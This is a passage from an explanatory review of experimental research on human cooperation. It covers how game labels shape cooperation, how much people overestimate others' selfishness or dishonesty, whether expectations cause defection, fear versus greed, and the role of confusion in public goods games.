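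Attempts to repeat the effect, collected in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), have had mixed results. Rege and Telle found that contributions to a group game were about 21 percentage points higher with a community label than with no label, but the study had only 40 participants and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Brandts and Schwieren compared "Community" with "Stock Exchange" among 93 people and found almost no difference. De Haan and Van Veldhuizen found that cooperation was 9 points lower under "Community" than under "Banker". Columbus and colleagues tested 204 people and found that cooperation was 11 points higher under "Community" than under "Stock Exchange". In *Playing a different game*, Columbus, Münich and Gerpott suggest that labels work by changing how much people think their interests conflict.

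### Do labels change beliefs or preferences?

Tore Ellingsen, Mollerstrom and two colleagues ran three experiments to find out why labels matter. In the first, one of the larger label experiments, 448 students in Stockholm made a single choice in either a "Stock Market Game" or a "Community Game". Some had partners who chose for themselves. For others, a computer chose for partners who knew nothing about the game, cooperating as often as real players of the game with that name.

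| Share who cooperated | Stock Market Game | Community Game |
|---|---|---|
| The partner chose | 26.4% | 44.9% |
| A computer chose for the partner | 26.8% | 28.7% |

If the community label had simply made people keener to cooperate, it should have done so whether a person or a computer chose for the partner. But a simple theory of expectations doesn't easily explain the result either, because the computer copied human choices and so was just as likely to cooperate. Ellingsen and colleagues favour a more specific explanation, in which many people want to be generous to a partner only if they think the partner is not selfish. The label helps such people coordinate, but a computer's move gives them no reason to think well of the person who receives the money.

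Another possibility was that people cooperated in the Community Game to look good. In the second experiment, the passive partner learned what the game was and what the other player had chosen, but the label still made no difference.

The third experiment used a version of the test described at the start of this section, in which one player moved first and the second stated in advance how he would respond to cooperation and to defection. Second movers were about equally willing to return cooperation under either name, so the label did not noticeably change what they wanted to do. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that labels work mainly through beliefs.

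They inferred this without measuring any beliefs, because they feared that asking for a forecast before the choice would affect the choice, and that the choice would influence a forecast made afterwards. The third experiment was also rather small. All its participants came from the Stockholm School of Economics, whose students had cooperated 21 percent of the time in the Stock Market Game and 35 percent in the Community Game in the first experiment. With roughly 68 second movers for each label, the third experiment had only slightly better than even odds of detecting a 14-point difference. It also took place three years after the first sessions and after the financial crisis, which, as Mollerstrom acknowledges, may have changed how students responded to the stock market label.

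Two experiments that did measure expectations gave less clear results. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) describes a repeated game in which some players moved after others. People contributed more under the "Wall Street" label than under "Community", the reverse of the original result. The difference disappeared after controlling for what players expected of each other and what they thought others expected of them. This fits the belief explanation, but the same thing would happen if players based their expectations on what they had already seen or on what they had decided to do.

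*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports the other experiment, in which 188 people in Zurich played the four-person public goods game described earlier, with 20 points each. In a single round, the labels changed neither contributions nor expectations. The participants then played ten more rounds, changing groups each time and seeing the results.

| Average per person | Contribution, round 1 | Expected of others, round 1 | Contribution, all ten rounds | Expected of others, all ten rounds |
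|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 11.8 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| No label | 10.4 | 10.6 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Wall Street | 10.5 | 11.2 | 7.4 | 9.0 |

People in the Wall Street group began with expectations at least as high as those in the Community group, and became more pessimistic only as contributions fell. So the label did not start the decline by lowering their expectations. Most of the difference came from people with a prosocial value orientation, who kept contributing in the Community group but gave up in the Wall Street group. Perhaps the Community label helped them persist after a disappointing round. But each label had only two sessions, and people in the same session influence each other, so a couple of unusually stingy players could account for much of the gap.

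When these participants used the strategy method to state their contributions in advance, the Wall Street group offered slightly more than the Community group, so there is no sign that the name made selfishness seem more acceptable.

A label may change more than people's expectations. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes a common view that a label brings to mind a mental model from past experience, which may include both rules for one's own behaviour and expectations about other people's. Someone who associates stock markets with ruthless traders could then become both more suspicious of others and more ruthless.

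### Games that make people suspicious

People can pick up expectations from a game even if it has a neutral name. Ockenfels and Schier (2019), in *Games as frames*, compared the effects of trust games and stag-hunt games, which are assurance games. In their main stag-hunt game, a player who defects gets 7 points. A player who cooperates gets 11 if the other player does too, and otherwise 1. In the trust game, the first mover can end the game with 7 points each or trust the second mover. The second mover can then share the gains, giving each of them 11, or take 14 and leave the first mover with 4. Only the trust game gives the first mover a reason to suspect that his partner would profit by letting him down.

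In the first experiment, people played five games of one kind without learning the results. They then predicted what share of earlier participants had cooperated in a stag-hunt game or trusted in a trust game. In the second experiment, people predicted others' behaviour in five games of one kind and then played a game themselves.

| | After stag-hunt games | After trust games |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cooperation in a stag-hunt game | 81% | 59% |
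| Predicted trust in a trust game | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperated in a stag-hunt game | 74% | 45% |
| Trusted as first mover in a trust game | 67% | 40% |
| Returned trust as second mover | 61% | 37% |

Ockenfels and Schier assigned people to the games at random and gave no feedback, so those who became suspicious had not been let down by anyone. The study had no group that began without any games, so trust games may have made people pessimistic, or stag-hunt games may have made them hopeful. Peysakhovich and Rand found a similar carry-over among people who did have experience of each other. After playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas, people were more generous and trusting in single games if the earlier conditions had supported cooperation than if they had not.

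Ockenfels and Schier measured what people expected of earlier participants, but not what players expected of their own partners, so the link between expectations and behaviour rests on comparing the two experiments. In the main stag-hunt game, the threshold belief for a selfish player is 60 percent, and the average predictions of 81 and 59 percent fall on either side of it. But pessimism can't be the whole explanation, because second movers in the trust game, who had nothing to predict, also became less cooperative. Ockenfels and Schier conclude that the earlier games affected preferences as well as beliefs.

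In the stag-hunt game, each group's most common choice was also the one that earned more. Among people who had first thought about stag-hunt games, cooperating earned 8.4 points on average, compared with 7 for defecting. Among those who had first thought about trust games, so many defected that cooperating earned only 5.5.

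## How accurate the expectation of selfishness is

People who learn to expect selfishness, whether from a lecture or from the name of a game, may still be right about the people they meet. Researchers test whether people expect too much selfishness by asking them to predict others' choices and comparing the predictions with the actual choices. They have found large errors in surveys and mostly small ones in laboratory games, where people sometimes expect too little selfishness.

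### Blood donors and smokers

Dale Miller, who proposed the norm of self-interest, had earlier tested the folk theory behind it with Rebecca Ratner in *The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest* (1998). In one of their studies, people said whether they would give blood and estimated how many of their peers would. According to the blog Experimental History, 63 percent said they would do it for free and 73 percent for $15, a difference that could be due to chance. But they thought that only 32 percent of their peers would do it for free. In another study, people overestimated how much someone's views on smoking policy depend on whether that person smokes.

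In *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021) repeated both studies with 800 Americans and 799 Britons, after registering their plans in advance. People overestimated the effect of payment on blood donation by 0.59 standard deviations in one sample and 0.57 in the other. For smoking, the overestimates were 0.75 and 0.84. They also measured communal orientation, roughly how much someone cares about other people's needs, and found that it did not predict the size of the error. If the error came from people assuming that others are like themselves, those who care more about others should have overestimated self-interest less.

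These studies compare predictions with what people say they would do, and people can say they would give blood without having to do it. Some may also not want to admit that $15 would make a difference to them. Since most people don't give blood, the guess of 32 percent could be closer to the share of peers who would really give than the 63 percent who said they would. A better test would ask people to predict choices that involve money.

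### A choice between $100 and $70

In *Homo cooperans*, Falk, Boneva and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 101,123 people in 125 countries, as part of the Gallup World Poll. Interviewers told participants they might be matched with a stranger from their own country. Each of the two could take $100 or $70 for themselves. If both took $70, the researchers would also donate $400 to fight global warming.

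| What he gets | The other takes $70 | The other takes $100 |
|---|---|---|
| He takes $70 | $70, and the charity gets $400 | $70 |
| He takes $100 | $100 | $100 |

After choosing, people guessed how many of 100 other respondents in their country would take only $70. Worldwide, 69 percent took only $70, but the average guess was 47 percent. The University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026) reports that people guessed too low in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86.0 percent cooperated and the average guess was 47.6 percent.

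Cooperation varied widely between countries. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on half of the sample, reported cooperation rates of 28 percent in Egypt and above 90 percent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. The rate was above 50 percent in 121 countries.

An error of 22 percentage points is large enough to change some people's best choice. Suppose a man would pay up to $50 to have the donation made. If he thinks the other person will cooperate with probability p, taking $70 is worth 70 + 50p to him and taking $100 is worth 100, so he should cooperate if p is at least 60 percent. He would therefore defect if he expected 47 percent cooperation, but cooperate if he knew the true figure was 69 percent.

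For someone who values the donation at v dollars, the threshold belief is 30/v.

| Value he puts on the donation | Threshold belief | If he expects 47% | If he expects 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 100% | Defects | Defects |
| $40 | 75% | Defects | Defects |
| $50 | 60% | Defects | Cooperates |
| $60 | 50% | Defects | Cooperates |
| $70 | 43% | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| $100 | 30% | Cooperates | Cooperates |

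By this calculation, the error changes the decision only for people who value the donation at between about $43 and $64. Those who value it less would defect even if they knew the true figure, and those who value it more cooperate despite the error.

Most people cooperated, despite the low average guess. If everyone had expected exactly 47 percent, all the cooperators would have had to value the donation at $64 or more, or have some other reason to take the smaller sum. More likely, expectations varied and many cooperators expected more than 47 percent. According to the University of Bonn, people who expected others to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves, with a very large difference in Finland and a much smaller one in Egypt.

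The figures also limit how much defection could have been due to pessimism. In Germany, people underestimated each other by 38 points, but only 14 percent of them defected, so correcting the error could have raised cooperation by at most 14 points. Some of those who defected presumably cared little about the donation and would have taken the $100 whatever they expected others to do.

### The message about climate change

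Falk and colleagues also tested whether they could change people's expectations. Before the choice, they told a random half of the sample that most of the world's population regards climate change as a serious problem. The University of Bonn reports that this raised both expected and actual cooperation. SAFE, the research institute where one of the economists works, describes the increase in cooperation as modest in *Around the world, the willingness to contribute to the common good* (2026).

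The researchers chose at random who heard the message, so the message must have caused both increases. But people may have cooperated more for some reason other than expecting more cooperation from others. The message was about concern for the climate and gave no cooperation rates, so it may also have made the donation seem more valuable. If the man in the example came to value the donation at $65 instead of $50, his threshold would fall from 60 to 46 percent. He would then cooperate even if he still expected only 47 percent of others to do so.

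The order of the questions adds to the difficulty, because people guessed after they had chosen. Those whom the message had persuaded to take $70 might then have assumed that it had persuaded others too. In that case, their own cooperation would have raised their guesses through social projection.

### What the 69 percent measures

In this experiment, two people who both cooperate get $70 each, while two who both defect get $100 each. They gain from cooperating only if they care about the donation, whereas in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma they would each get more money than if both defected. Nobody makes money from a partner's cooperation either, since a person who takes $100 gets that amount whatever the partner does. A respondent who expected few people to take $70 may therefore have thought his compatriots were selfish, or only that they were unconcerned about global warming or suspicious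 of charities.

People could also look generous at little cost by taking $70. In 114 countries the choice could have real consequences, but the researchers drew one of those countries and paid one in ten of its participants. Each person had about one chance in 1,140 of being paid, so choosing $70 cost them less than 3 cents on average. In the other 11 countries the choice was hypothetical. People gave their answers to an interviewer, by telephone or face to face, and some may have wanted to make a good impression.

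Andre and colleagues give some evidence that the answers reflect more than a wish to seem cooperative. Countries where more people took $70 had higher rates of Covid vaccination and blood donation. They also tended to have higher cooperation in two earlier experiments that used the same game in many countries, though not in an index that other researchers compiled from more than 1,500 separate studies. But these comparisons can't show whether 69 percent is too high. If people everywhere overstated their willingness to cooperate by ten percentage points, the more cooperative countries would still rank higher.

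The wording of the prediction also matters. Under the replication instructions by Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2026), people had to predict how many other respondents would choose $70 when asked the same question. Someone who didn't consider that others might be tempted to give a flattering answer might guess too low, even if he knew well how his compatriots behave when more is at stake.

### Lying for a bonus

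People also overestimate how many others will cheat. In *Beliefs versus Reality* (2026), Jareef Martuza, Helge Thorbjørnsen and Hallgeir Sjåstad combined 11 of their own experiments, in which people could lie anonymously for a small bonus. In the task they used most often, participants thought of a number, watched a die roll and reported whether they had guessed correctly (Dolan, *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*, 2026).

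The researchers can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they can estimate the share of liars from the number of people who report a correct guess. If everyone is honest, about 17 in 100 people will report one. If 30 percent are willing to lie, about 42 will report one, because about 25 of the 83 who guessed wrong will say that they guessed right.

Participants also estimated what percentage of others would lie. Across 31 comparisons and 8,126 responses, they overestimated it by an average of 13.6 percentage points. About 64 percent guessed at least 5 points too high, while about a quarter guessed too low. Both honest and dishonest participants made the error, so they can't all have been projecting their own dishonesty onto others. The error was larger when real money was at stake than in hypothetical stories about shopping.

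A separate group of 285 managers was less accurate, predicting that 55 percent of people would lie in the die game, when about 30 percent do. Managers who thought dishonesty was more common also wanted stricter measures against theft and fraud. This fits Ylikoski's suggestion that suspicious people design institutions to stop cheats, though managers who already favoured surveillance might also be more inclined to believe it is needed.

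Martuza and his colleagues then told some people the true rate. Among 981 adults, those who read that 70 percent of people are honest in such tests expressed more trust in others and less cynicism than a control group. Among 741 managers, the same information reduced support for surveillance in five of six imagined situations. The managers only said what they would favour, so the researchers don't know whether any would run a workplace differently.

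Martuza's participants were all Americans recruited online, but Alper, Toribio-Flórez and colleagues found that people in Turkey, Canada and South Africa also tended to overestimate others' dishonesty (*Stronger Conspiracy Beliefs Are Associated With a Stronger Tendency to Act Dishonestly*).

Lying about a die roll isn't quite the same as defecting, since it takes money from an experimenter, not another player. Martuza and his colleagues also used a colour-matching task in which a lie cost an anonymous partner money. Even so, someone might cheat a research budget and still do his share in a group, so people's belief that others lie is only indirect evidence of what they would expect from others in a social dilemma.

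### People who guess well

In *Humans expect generosity*, Brañas-Garza, Rodríguez-Lara and Sánchez (2017) collected 255 guesses from 205 people about how much others had given away in a dictator game, in which a selfish player gives nothing. In most versions, the sum to divide was €10, and a guesser earned €5 for an exact guess and €1 for being one euro off.

The most common guess was an equal split, and 60 percent of guesses were for €4 or more. Only about 10 to 15 percent of people predicted that the giver would keep everything, and in one version nobody did. In four of the six versions, the guesses did not differ noticeably from what people had given. Each version had between about 27 and 50 guesses, so the researchers could have missed a modest error, but probably not one as large as the gap in *Homo cooperans*.

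In the other two versions, people were too hopeful. In one, students in Mexico divided 200 pesos, enough for 25 beers at a local canteen, and left by the back door before the recipients came in. In the other, recipients in Granada found envelopes with money from an earlier experiment and never saw the givers. Recipients expected about as much in these versions as in the others, but the givers were less generous. The recipients seem not to have realised that larger sums or greater distance would make people stingier.

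People also predict well in public goods games. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had 236 people play ten rounds in groups of three people and one computer program, which the researchers presented as either another person or an AI. Each player had 100 tokens a round, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and shared it equally.

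At the end of the experiment, players estimated how much the others had contributed. The median estimate was 40.8 tokens and the median contribution was 41.0. Players who thought the program was human underestimated by 0.8 tokens, and those who thought it was an AI overestimated by 0.3. Players had seen the group's total after every round, so the question tested their memory at least as much as their ability to predict.

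Before giving these estimates, they had also played a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, supposedly with a member of their former group, and predicted that person's choice. Roughly 10 to 20 percent expected cooperation but defected, and a similar share expected defection but cooperated. The share who predicted cooperation was therefore within about 10 points of the share who cooperated. By then, they had ten rounds of experience with each other.

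Players can guess well without this experience. In the first round of the Zurich experiment on the Wall Street and Community labels, the average guess was within one token of the average contribution, out of a possible 20. Over all ten rounds, players expected others to give 0.7 to 1.6 tokens more than they did, depending on the label. Players lowered their expectations as contributions fell, but not by enough. Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite similar evidence that people in repeated games keep expecting cooperation as it declines. In such groups, conditional cooperators contribute too much for a while because they are too optimistic.

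### Why the results differ

One possible reason is that people tend to guess close to half, whatever the true figure is. The table converts some of the results into percentages. The London figure comes from the sequential prisoner's dilemma that Blanco and colleagues used to test projection, and the Zurich figure comes from the groups that saw no label.

| What people estimated | Average or median estimate | Actual figure |
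|---|---|---|
| Peers who would give blood for free | 32% | 63% |
| Compatriots who would take $70 | 47% | 69% |
| People who would not lie for a bonus | About 56% | About 70% |
| London students who would return cooperation | 51% | 55% |
| Tokens that others contributed in Zurich, over ten rounds | 48% | 42% |
| Tokens that others contributed in groups with a program | 41% | 41% |

Except for blood donation, the estimates lie between 41 and 56 percent, while the actual figures range from 41 to 70. A guess of about half is accurate when about half of people cooperate, but too low when 70 percent do. So people who looked perceptive in the laboratory might have looked cynical in the Gallup poll without thinking any differently. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, reports that guesses about climate-friendly behaviour also tend towards the middle,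 with people overestimating rare behaviours and underestimating common ones.

A pull towards the middle can't explain everything. It should never take a guess past the middle, but the managers thought most people would lie when most don't. It should also have made people guess too high in the four countries where no more than half the population cooperated. But people guessed too low in all but one of the 125 countries, so they apparently guessed too low in at least three of these four. Guesses also respond somewhat to circumstances. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, for instance, people expected more cooperation when it paid better. People also seem to have some real pessimism, at least about strangers in their own country, but the 22-point gap may overstate it.

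The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Beliefs about people's prosociality*, Molnár and Heintz compared what people said about others with what they were willing to bet on. In one game, an allocator could take 600 points and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and leave 700. Without knowing the allocator's choice, the other player could accept what the allocator left or take a sure amount instead. The allocator didn't know the other player had this alternative.

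A player who is certain the other will choose generously should refuse any sure amount below 700, and one who thinks a generous choice is impossible should take anything above 300. A player who doesn't mind risk and switches to the sure amount at 500 must think the chance of a generous choice is about one-half. Molnár and Heintz varied the sure amount across 20 decisions in each game and inferred people's beliefs from their choices. They asked people only afterwards to estimate how many in 100 had chosen each option, and did not pay them for accuracy.

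People underestimated others' generosity on both measures, but their stated estimates were more pessimistic than their decisions. Perhaps cynicism is easier to express when no money depends on it. If so, a survey that only asks for a number, as the Gallup poll did, will make people seem more suspicious than they are when they have to act. But the way of asking can't explain the whole difference, because Mutzner's players also stated a number and got it nearly right.

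Those players had a more obvious advantage because they had watched the same group for ten rounds. A survey respondent has never seen how a random sample of his compatriots chooses between $70 and $100. The cases of selfishness he remembers may also be unrepresentative, since people talk about cheats more than about honest expense claims. The first round in Zurich shows that the average guess can be good without experience, but experience gives people a chance to notice that they are wrong.

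It may also matter whose behaviour people are predicting. Students in a laboratory predict the choices of other students, whom they know something about, while respondents in the Gallup poll have to judge a whole country. But distance alone doesn't seem to make people more pessimistic. When Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked 50 new people to guess what strangers had given a week earlier, their guesses were about as high as the recipients' had been. To separate the effect of the population from that of the game, researchers could ask the same people to predict how both fellow students and compatriots would choose between $100 and $70.

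Even when the average guess is accurate, many people may be too pessimistic to cooperate. In London, participants guessed on average that 4.6 of the nine others in their session would return cooperation, and about five would have. The 17 people who guessed three or fewer all defected, but given the true rate, they would have earned more on average by cooperating.

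## Whether the expectation causes the defection

The 17 London students who expected little cooperation may have defected because of that expectation. Or they may have been inclined to defect from the start and assumed others were too. The same doubt arises in almost every experiment in which people both predict others' choices and make their own, because the two are nearly always correlated.

*Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) pooled social dilemma experiments from 1960 to 2011. Across 142 sets of results, people's expectations of their partners had an average correlation of 0.58 with their own cooperation, so expectations are associated with about a third of the variance in cooperation (0.58² ≈ 0.34). The average was the same in single-round games as in repeated ones, which suggests that people weren't only worrying about how their partners would respond later.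 The correlation varied widely between experiments, though, and was negative in one group of 13 people.

In the main study of *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2024), 952 people in Britain and Austria each made a single decision in a group of four. Most had 100 tokens to keep or contribute. Someone who expected the others' average contribution to be 10 tokens higher gave between 6 and 10 more, depending on the sample.

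### Which comes first?

A person who has decided to keep his tokens may predict that others will keep theirs because he assumes they are like him. He may also predict it to excuse his choice, since protecting himself from selfish people looks better than taking advantage of generous ones. In both cases his choice shapes his expectation. Something else may also shape both, such as how much he trusts people in general.

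If the third possibility were true, so that one trait caused both and expectations had no effect of their own, the correlation between expectations and cooperation would equal the trait's correlation with expectations multiplied by its correlation with cooperation. Balliet and Van Lange found a correlation of 0.26 between general trust and cooperation. Even if trust determined people's expectations perfectly, it would therefore produce a correlation of only 0.26, less than half of what experiments find. For social value orientation, multiplying Pletzer and colleagues' figures of 0.21 and 0.32 gives about 0.07. Questionnaires measure traits imprecisely, so the true figures are probably higher. Something that no questionnaire covers, such as how a person read the instructions, could also affect both his expectation and his choice.

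If people guess low to excuse themselves, the correlation should be higher when they choose first and guess afterwards. In the pooled experiments it was 0.55 when people guessed afterwards and 0.58 when they guessed first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two figures come from different experiments, but Struwe and colleagues also reversed the order for 236 of their British participants and found no systematic difference. This is evidence against excuses invented after the choice, but not against projection, because a person may know what he is going to do before anyone asks him to predict what others will do.

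In 1977, Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee had groups of eight people make a single choice for real money, and found signs of projection. Balliet and Van Lange list correlations of 0.60 and 0.74 for the two parts of this experiment. In the second part, observers who had no choice to make also predicted what the group would do. Their predictions varied less than those of the group's members, which suggests that the members' own choices had made their predictions vary more. Messé and Sivacek set out in 1979 to decide between excuses and projection, and favoured projection. The correlation among their 172 participants was 0.48.

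So some of the correlation probably exists because people expect others to act as they themselves do. To find out whether expectations also affect choices, researchers have to either remove the need to guess what others will do or change what people expect.

### Taking away the need to guess

With the strategy method, participants don't have to guess what others will contribute. Each fills in a table saying how much he would give for every average contribution the others might make. If he would give nothing when the others give nothing and 12 tokens when they average 15, projection can't explain the difference, because he is the same person in both rows and has no prediction to make or to use as an excuse.

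The first experiment of this kind, by Fischbacher and colleagues, had only 44 participants, all students in Zurich who knew they would play once. Besides filling in the table, each decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute without knowing what the others would do.

| Type of table | Students | Average contribution without knowing what others gave |
|---|---|---|
| Gave more when the others gave more | 22 | 8.4 |
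| Gave nothing in any row | 13 | 2.0 |
| Gave more up to a point, then less | 6 | 9.0 |
| Other patterns | 3 | 12.7 |

Even the conditional cooperators were a little stingy. Only four of the 22 matched the others exactly, and the group offered more than the others' average in just 12 percent of their answers. The free riders entered only zeros in their tables, yet they gave 2 tokens on average when they had to decide without knowing what the others gave, so a table evidently doesn't predict a person's behaviour perfectly.

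Later experiments have found much the same types. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 people. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people would contribute a fixed amount regardless of what others did. In the small unstimulated comparison group of the brain-stimulation experiment in *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, 54 percent were conditional cooperators and 21 percent were free riders.

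Because few people give unconditionally, most contributors would give less if they knew that others were giving less. Pessimism could therefore put nearly all of a group's cooperation at risk, including that of its most generous members.

The table has two weaknesses as a test of expectations. People filling it in know exactly what the others will give, while in most games they have only a guess, which they may not trust. They may also think that a form with 21 rows calls for varied answers. That can't fully explain the results, since 13 of the 44 students wrote zero in every row, but it could have made a few undecided people look like conditional cooperators.

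### Changing what people expect

Researchers can also change expectations at random and see whether choices change too. Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker did this in *Beliefs and Actions in the Trust Game* (2014). They altered the amount that second movers sent back and told first movers about it, so that some had reason to expect more than others. These differences in expectations affected how much first movers sent, which is good evidence that expectations can cause choices. However, even a selfish first mover should send more if he expects more back, so the result doesn't show that people would give up money for partners they expect to cooperate.

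Bose and Sgroi (2022), in *The role of personality beliefs and “small talk” in strategic behaviour*, had 338 people at the University of Warwick play a public goods game in pairs. Each player had 20 tokens, and every token put in the pot paid 0.75 tokens to each of the two players. A player therefore lost a quarter of a token for each one he contributed, so a selfish player should give nothing, whatever he expects his partner to give. Before they knew anything about the game, about half of the players chatted with their partners by text for four minutes, while the rest did an unrelated task. All the players then guessed their partner's contribution and chose their own.

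| Average number of tokens | Expected from the partner | Contributed |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Chat | 13.0 | 12.6 |

The chat raised expectations by 2.7 tokens and contributions by 2.8. If it raised contributions only by raising expectations, each extra token that people expected led them to give about one more. But people who have just had a friendly conversation may also give more because they like each other better, so the estimate of one token is probably too high.

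Asking people what they expect others to do can change what they do themselves. In *Thinking Like a Game Theorist* (2000), the economist Rachel Croson found that people who had to predict others' choices cooperated less than people who did not, in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. In a London experiment, however, twice as many first movers cooperated when they had to guess how others would respond.

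The difference between the games may explain this. Someone who thinks hard about a prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous choices may notice that defecting pays more whatever the other player does, while a first mover in the London game may notice instead that many second movers would return his cooperation. In both experiments, some of those who made no prediction had apparently not thought much about the others. Their defection can't have rested on a considered belief that others are selfish, although a vague suspicion might have been enough to make them defect.

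### Fear and greed

A person who defects because he expects others to defect is trying not to be exploited. If he expects them to cooperate and defects anyway, he is exploiting them. Researchers often call these two motives fear and greed. Pessimism about others can explain only defection from fear.

Kurzban and colleagues (2001) point out that fear has two meanings here. People may be afraid of giving more than free riders do, or of wasting their contribution on a project that fails. A person with only the second fear wouldn't mind free riders as long as enough others contributed.

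Ordinary public goods games can't separate fear from greed, because a token costs the contributor the same whether the others give everything or nothing. Struwe and colleagues raised the return on each token from 0.4 to 0.8, which cut the net cost of contributing it from 0.6 to 0.2. This reduced both the gain from free riding and the loss from being exploited, but contributions hardly changed. Expectations hardly changed either, which Struwe and colleagues give as one reason contributions stayed the same. The result is still surprising, because a lower cost should reduce how much conditional cooperators need others to give before they contribute, even if they expect no more from them. Charness and colleagues, by contrast, found that people in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more, and expected more cooperation, when cooperation paid better.

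Participants in Struwe's study also reported their motives afterwards. Those who mentioned mistrust had given 15 percentage points less of their tokens than those who didn't, after allowing for the other motives they mentioned. Those who mentioned selfishness had given 6 points less. This makes fear seem more important than greed, but mistrust is more respectable to admit than selfishness.

Pooled results from the prisoner's dilemma are ambiguous for another reason. Balliet and Van Lange measured how closely the players' interests aligned by dividing R − P, the gain from mutual cooperation, by T − S, the gap between the best and worst payoffs. The correlation between expectations and cooperation averaged 0.65 in experiments where this index was 0.33, and 0.45 where it was 0.50. Expectations seem to matter more when interests conflict more. But either a bigger temptation or a bigger loss from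 being exploited lowers the index, so the results don't show which of the two makes expectations matter more.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in a 1980 review, *Social Dilemmas*, that people will cooperate only if they have some reason to believe that others won't defect. *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986) describes later experiments in which he and his colleagues tried removing fear and greed one at a time. For example, suppose seven people have $5 each, and all of them will get a $10 bonus if at least five give up their $5.

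| What one person ends up with | Three or fewer others give | Exactly four others give | Five or more others give |
|---|---|---|---|
| He gives his $5 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| He keeps his $5 | $5 | $5 | $15 |

If exactly four others give, his $5 secures the bonus and he should give it. Otherwise he does better by keeping it, because the project would either fail anyway or succeed without him.

A money-back guarantee removes the fear of losing the $5. If too few people give, those who gave get their money back, so the $0 in the table becomes $5. A "fair share" rule removes the greed instead. If the project succeeds, everyone has to pay, so the $15 becomes $10 and nobody can profit by letting others pay. Under this rule, someone who gives to a failed project still loses the $5.

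In three experiments, the guarantee produced no more contributions than the ordinary version of the game, while the fair-share rule raised them significantly. The simplest reading is that greed held people back more than fear did. If the main obstacle had been fear of losing their own money, the guarantee should have raised contributions.

But each rule also changes what people can expect of each other. Under the fair-share rule, a player knows that others can't gain by free riding on a successful project, so he has less reason to fear that they won't contribute. Under the guarantee, a player who expects the project to succeed has a reason to keep his $5, and he can see that the others have the same reason, so confidence that the guarantee will work could make it fail. The players' predictions gave this explanation some support, but Dawes and colleagues concluded that differences in motives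 were also needed to explain the results. The experiments are therefore evidence that insuring people against loss isn't enough to make them contribute, but weaker evidence that expectations don't matter.

Refunds have worked better outside the laboratory. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, asked 3,000 households to donate to a university's fundraising campaign. Donations were higher when households were promised their money back if the campaign missed its target. People who give to a university may be less interested in free riding than players in a laboratory, in which case the fear of wasting their money would explain more of their reluctance to give.

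A player who moves second after seeing the other cooperate no longer risks being exploited, so if he defects, he is exploiting the other player. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2024) reports an experiment in which people said how they would respond as second movers in eight prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Most of them returned cooperation in some games and exploited it in others. They were more likely to return it when defecting would gain them less or hurt the first mover more. Whether a conditional cooperator returns cooperation therefore depends on the payoffs, and a large enough gain from defecting can make him act like a free rider without any change in what he expects.

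The first mover in London had the opposite problem, since he could be exploited but couldn't exploit anyone. Among those who hadn't made a guess, far more defected as first movers than would have exploited cooperation as second movers, so more of them seem to have defected out of fear or simple thoughtlessness than out of greed.

### Playing with computers

All this assumes that conditional cooperators are responding to other people. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play public goods games with computers and found the same types of player as in games with humans. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half of the players still looked like conditional cooperators, and they misunderstood the game more often than free riders did.

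Fairness is an odd reason to match a computer's contributions, since a computer doesn't benefit from anyone's tokens. A contributor loses the same amount on each token whatever the others do, but some players may have thought that contributing would earn them more when the others contributed more. If this mistake is common, a person's table may show how he thinks the game works and reveal little about his concern for the group.

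Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, but let participants start only after they had answered a set of questions correctly. Only 2.5 to 4 percent then failed a further question about how much to contribute to earn the most. Wang and colleagues concluded that people contribute to human groups mainly because they care about others, and may contribute to groups of computers to follow a social norm.

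In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) were not persuaded by Wang's studies. In one of the two, 74 percent of participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. These participants may have thought that their choice could influence the others within the round. Strømland and colleagues also cite a study of 2,042 people in which about 40 percent got a similar question wrong despite having passed a quiz. So the ten control questions that participants in Zurich had to answer are a weaker safeguard against confusion than they seem.

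Fosgaard and Wengström, two of the researchers behind that larger study, add in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024) that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer questions and less feedback. Without one, Wang and colleagues can't tell whether better instruction reduced the confusion. In *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Wang and colleagues answer that experimenters should try to minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

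Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies would earn the most for themselves and which would earn the most for the group. This had no statistically significant effect on participants' tables, contributions or expectations. If people had been matching others only because they didn't know how to earn the most for themselves, the information should have made more of them free ride. But participants may not have understood it, just as people who pass a quiz may still misunderstand the game.

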